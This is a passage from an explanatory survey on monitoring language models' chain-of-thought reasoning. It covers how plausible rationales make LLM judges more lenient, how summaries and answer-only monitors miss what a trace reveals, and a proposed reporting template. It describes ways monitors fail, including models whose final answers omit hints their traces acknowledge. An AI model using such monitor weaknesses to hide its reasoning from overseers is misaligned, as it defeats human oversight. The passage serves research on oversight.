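The 11,662 operations are elementary ones, such as adding two numbers, so they amount to far fewer than 11,662 steps of reasoning. Still, short problems like those in GSM-DC can fit within this limit, so the argument gives little assurance about them. It applies better to long olympiad traces.

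Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have to assume that the tokens are readable, which Levy and colleagues question. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows how much this assumption can affect the result. DiffusionGemma is a text-diffusion model, which drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several passes. Its calculated limit is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma model if its intermediate drafts are readable, and 28.6 times if they aren't. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) warns, as its title indicates, that monitoring can fail even when the model needs the written reasoning.

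In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to score reasoning traces for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the trace, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Traces from leading models scored high on difficult benchmarks. These scores are useful for monitoring, but they don't measure whether a trace is faithful to the model's reasoning. For example, "4 times 6 is 24, and 24 minus 5 is 19" would get full marks on both even if the model had memorized the answer.

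### Judges that accept plausible explanations

A persuasive rationale can mislead the models that researchers use as judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 vision-language models to judge answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The judges had no answer key, and each saw the same answers with and without an explanation. The table shows the average share of answers they rejected.

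| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| A chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.7 percentage points with a plain justification and by 13.8 with a chain of thought, about as much as with deliberate persuasion. Judges also rejected fewer right answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the problem.

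To separate leniency from poorer judgment, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(wrong answers rejected) − *z*(right answers rejected)

*c* = ½ [*z*(wrong answers rejected) + *z*(right answers rejected)]

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A higher *d*′ means the judge distinguishes right from wrong answers better, and a lower *c* means it accepts answers more readily. Calculated from the averages in the table, *d*′ rises only from 0.54 to 0.63 when the judges see a chain of thought, while *c* falls from −0.46 to −0.88. The judges became more lenient without becoming clearly better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

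Judges became slightly stricter when the explanation was generic text that offered no support for the answer, and much stricter when it was taken from a different question. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the question first, helped on average but not for every model. The instruction to be conservative raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1.0.

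These judges decided whether answers were right, which is a different task from deciding whether a step uses a distractor. The result is still a good reason to grade answers against a key, or at least to hide the rationale from the judge.

A model judging another model's reasoning can miss errors even when it has a reference answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three OpenAI models grade other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. For analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, their majority verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have matched 53%. Across analyses by three models, the judges marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. They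 accepted one containing the claim that null characters hidden in a string would cause a memory overflow, although all the functions involved stop at the first null character.

### Summaries and closed models

Some companies release a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can drop hesitation and backtracking and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, though they didn't test this. In the pens problem, a summary might leave out a sentence dismissing the sister's age, or a recount prompted by the distractor. The drift score would then measure changes in the summaries rather than in the traces. Repeating the runs would reveal random variation in the summaries but not anything they consistently omit.

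Someone who reads only the final answer can miss even more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that a monitor that read only the answers from gpt-oss-120b or Step-3.5-Flash would miss over 90% of the cases where the trace acknowledged a misleading hint.

Testing whether a written rationale matches a model's internal computation requires access to the model's internal values. Outside researchers therefore run such tests mainly on open models, and the results may not hold for the strongest closed ones.

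Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a clear result either. Li and colleagues found a pattern of activity in the DeepSeek model that was associated with identifying a security flaw. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, but removing random patterns changed the verdict in 5 to 11. In another experiment, they tried seven times to find where in the model an expert's opinion took effect, but never identified a specific place. They note that the influence may be spread across the network, or that their methods may have missed it.

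### What a report should state

Li and colleagues propose that researchers attach a short statement to any claim about reasoning traces. The statement lists the property claimed, the material examined, and the links from the model to its trace, its answer and the monitor's verdict. Researchers mark each link that the claim depends on as supported, unsupported or assumed. A claim fails if any of these links is unsupported, and it is only conditional if one is assumed.

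Their example shows why the comparison used for each link matters. A monitor correctly identified whether an expert's opinion had changed the answer in all 22 cases, so they mark the link to the monitor as supported. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the result doesn't show that the trace helped. A distraction test that uses a judge should also report how accurate the judge is without the rationale.

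For the pens problem, a careful report would cover the following.

| Part of the report | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether it concerns the answer, the wording, the use of the sister's age, or the model's internal computation |
| Material examined | The model version, and whether the text is a raw trace, a summary or a final answer |
| Added text | Its exact wording, whether it is a distractor or a cue, how the tester confirmed that the answer stays 19, and the neutral sentence used for comparison |
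| Runs | The temperature, the number of runs per prompt, both noise floors and the significance test |
| Answers | Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right, as well as the change in average accuracy |
| Rationales | The drift score, and separate counts of steps that use, reject or ignore the age |
| Judge | Its instructions, its agreement with independent human labels, and its results without the rationale |
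| Dependence on the text | The results of swapping traces in both orders, or a statement that nobody tested this |
| Internal computation | The results of probes or interventions, or a statement that nobody tested this |

With the invented figures from the earlier examples, the conclusion could read: "In 20 runs of each prompt, adding the age produced an excess drift of 0.04 (*p* = 0.02). Accuracy fell by 30 points, of which 24 to 26 were due to changes in the written steps. We did not test whether those steps match the model's internal computation."
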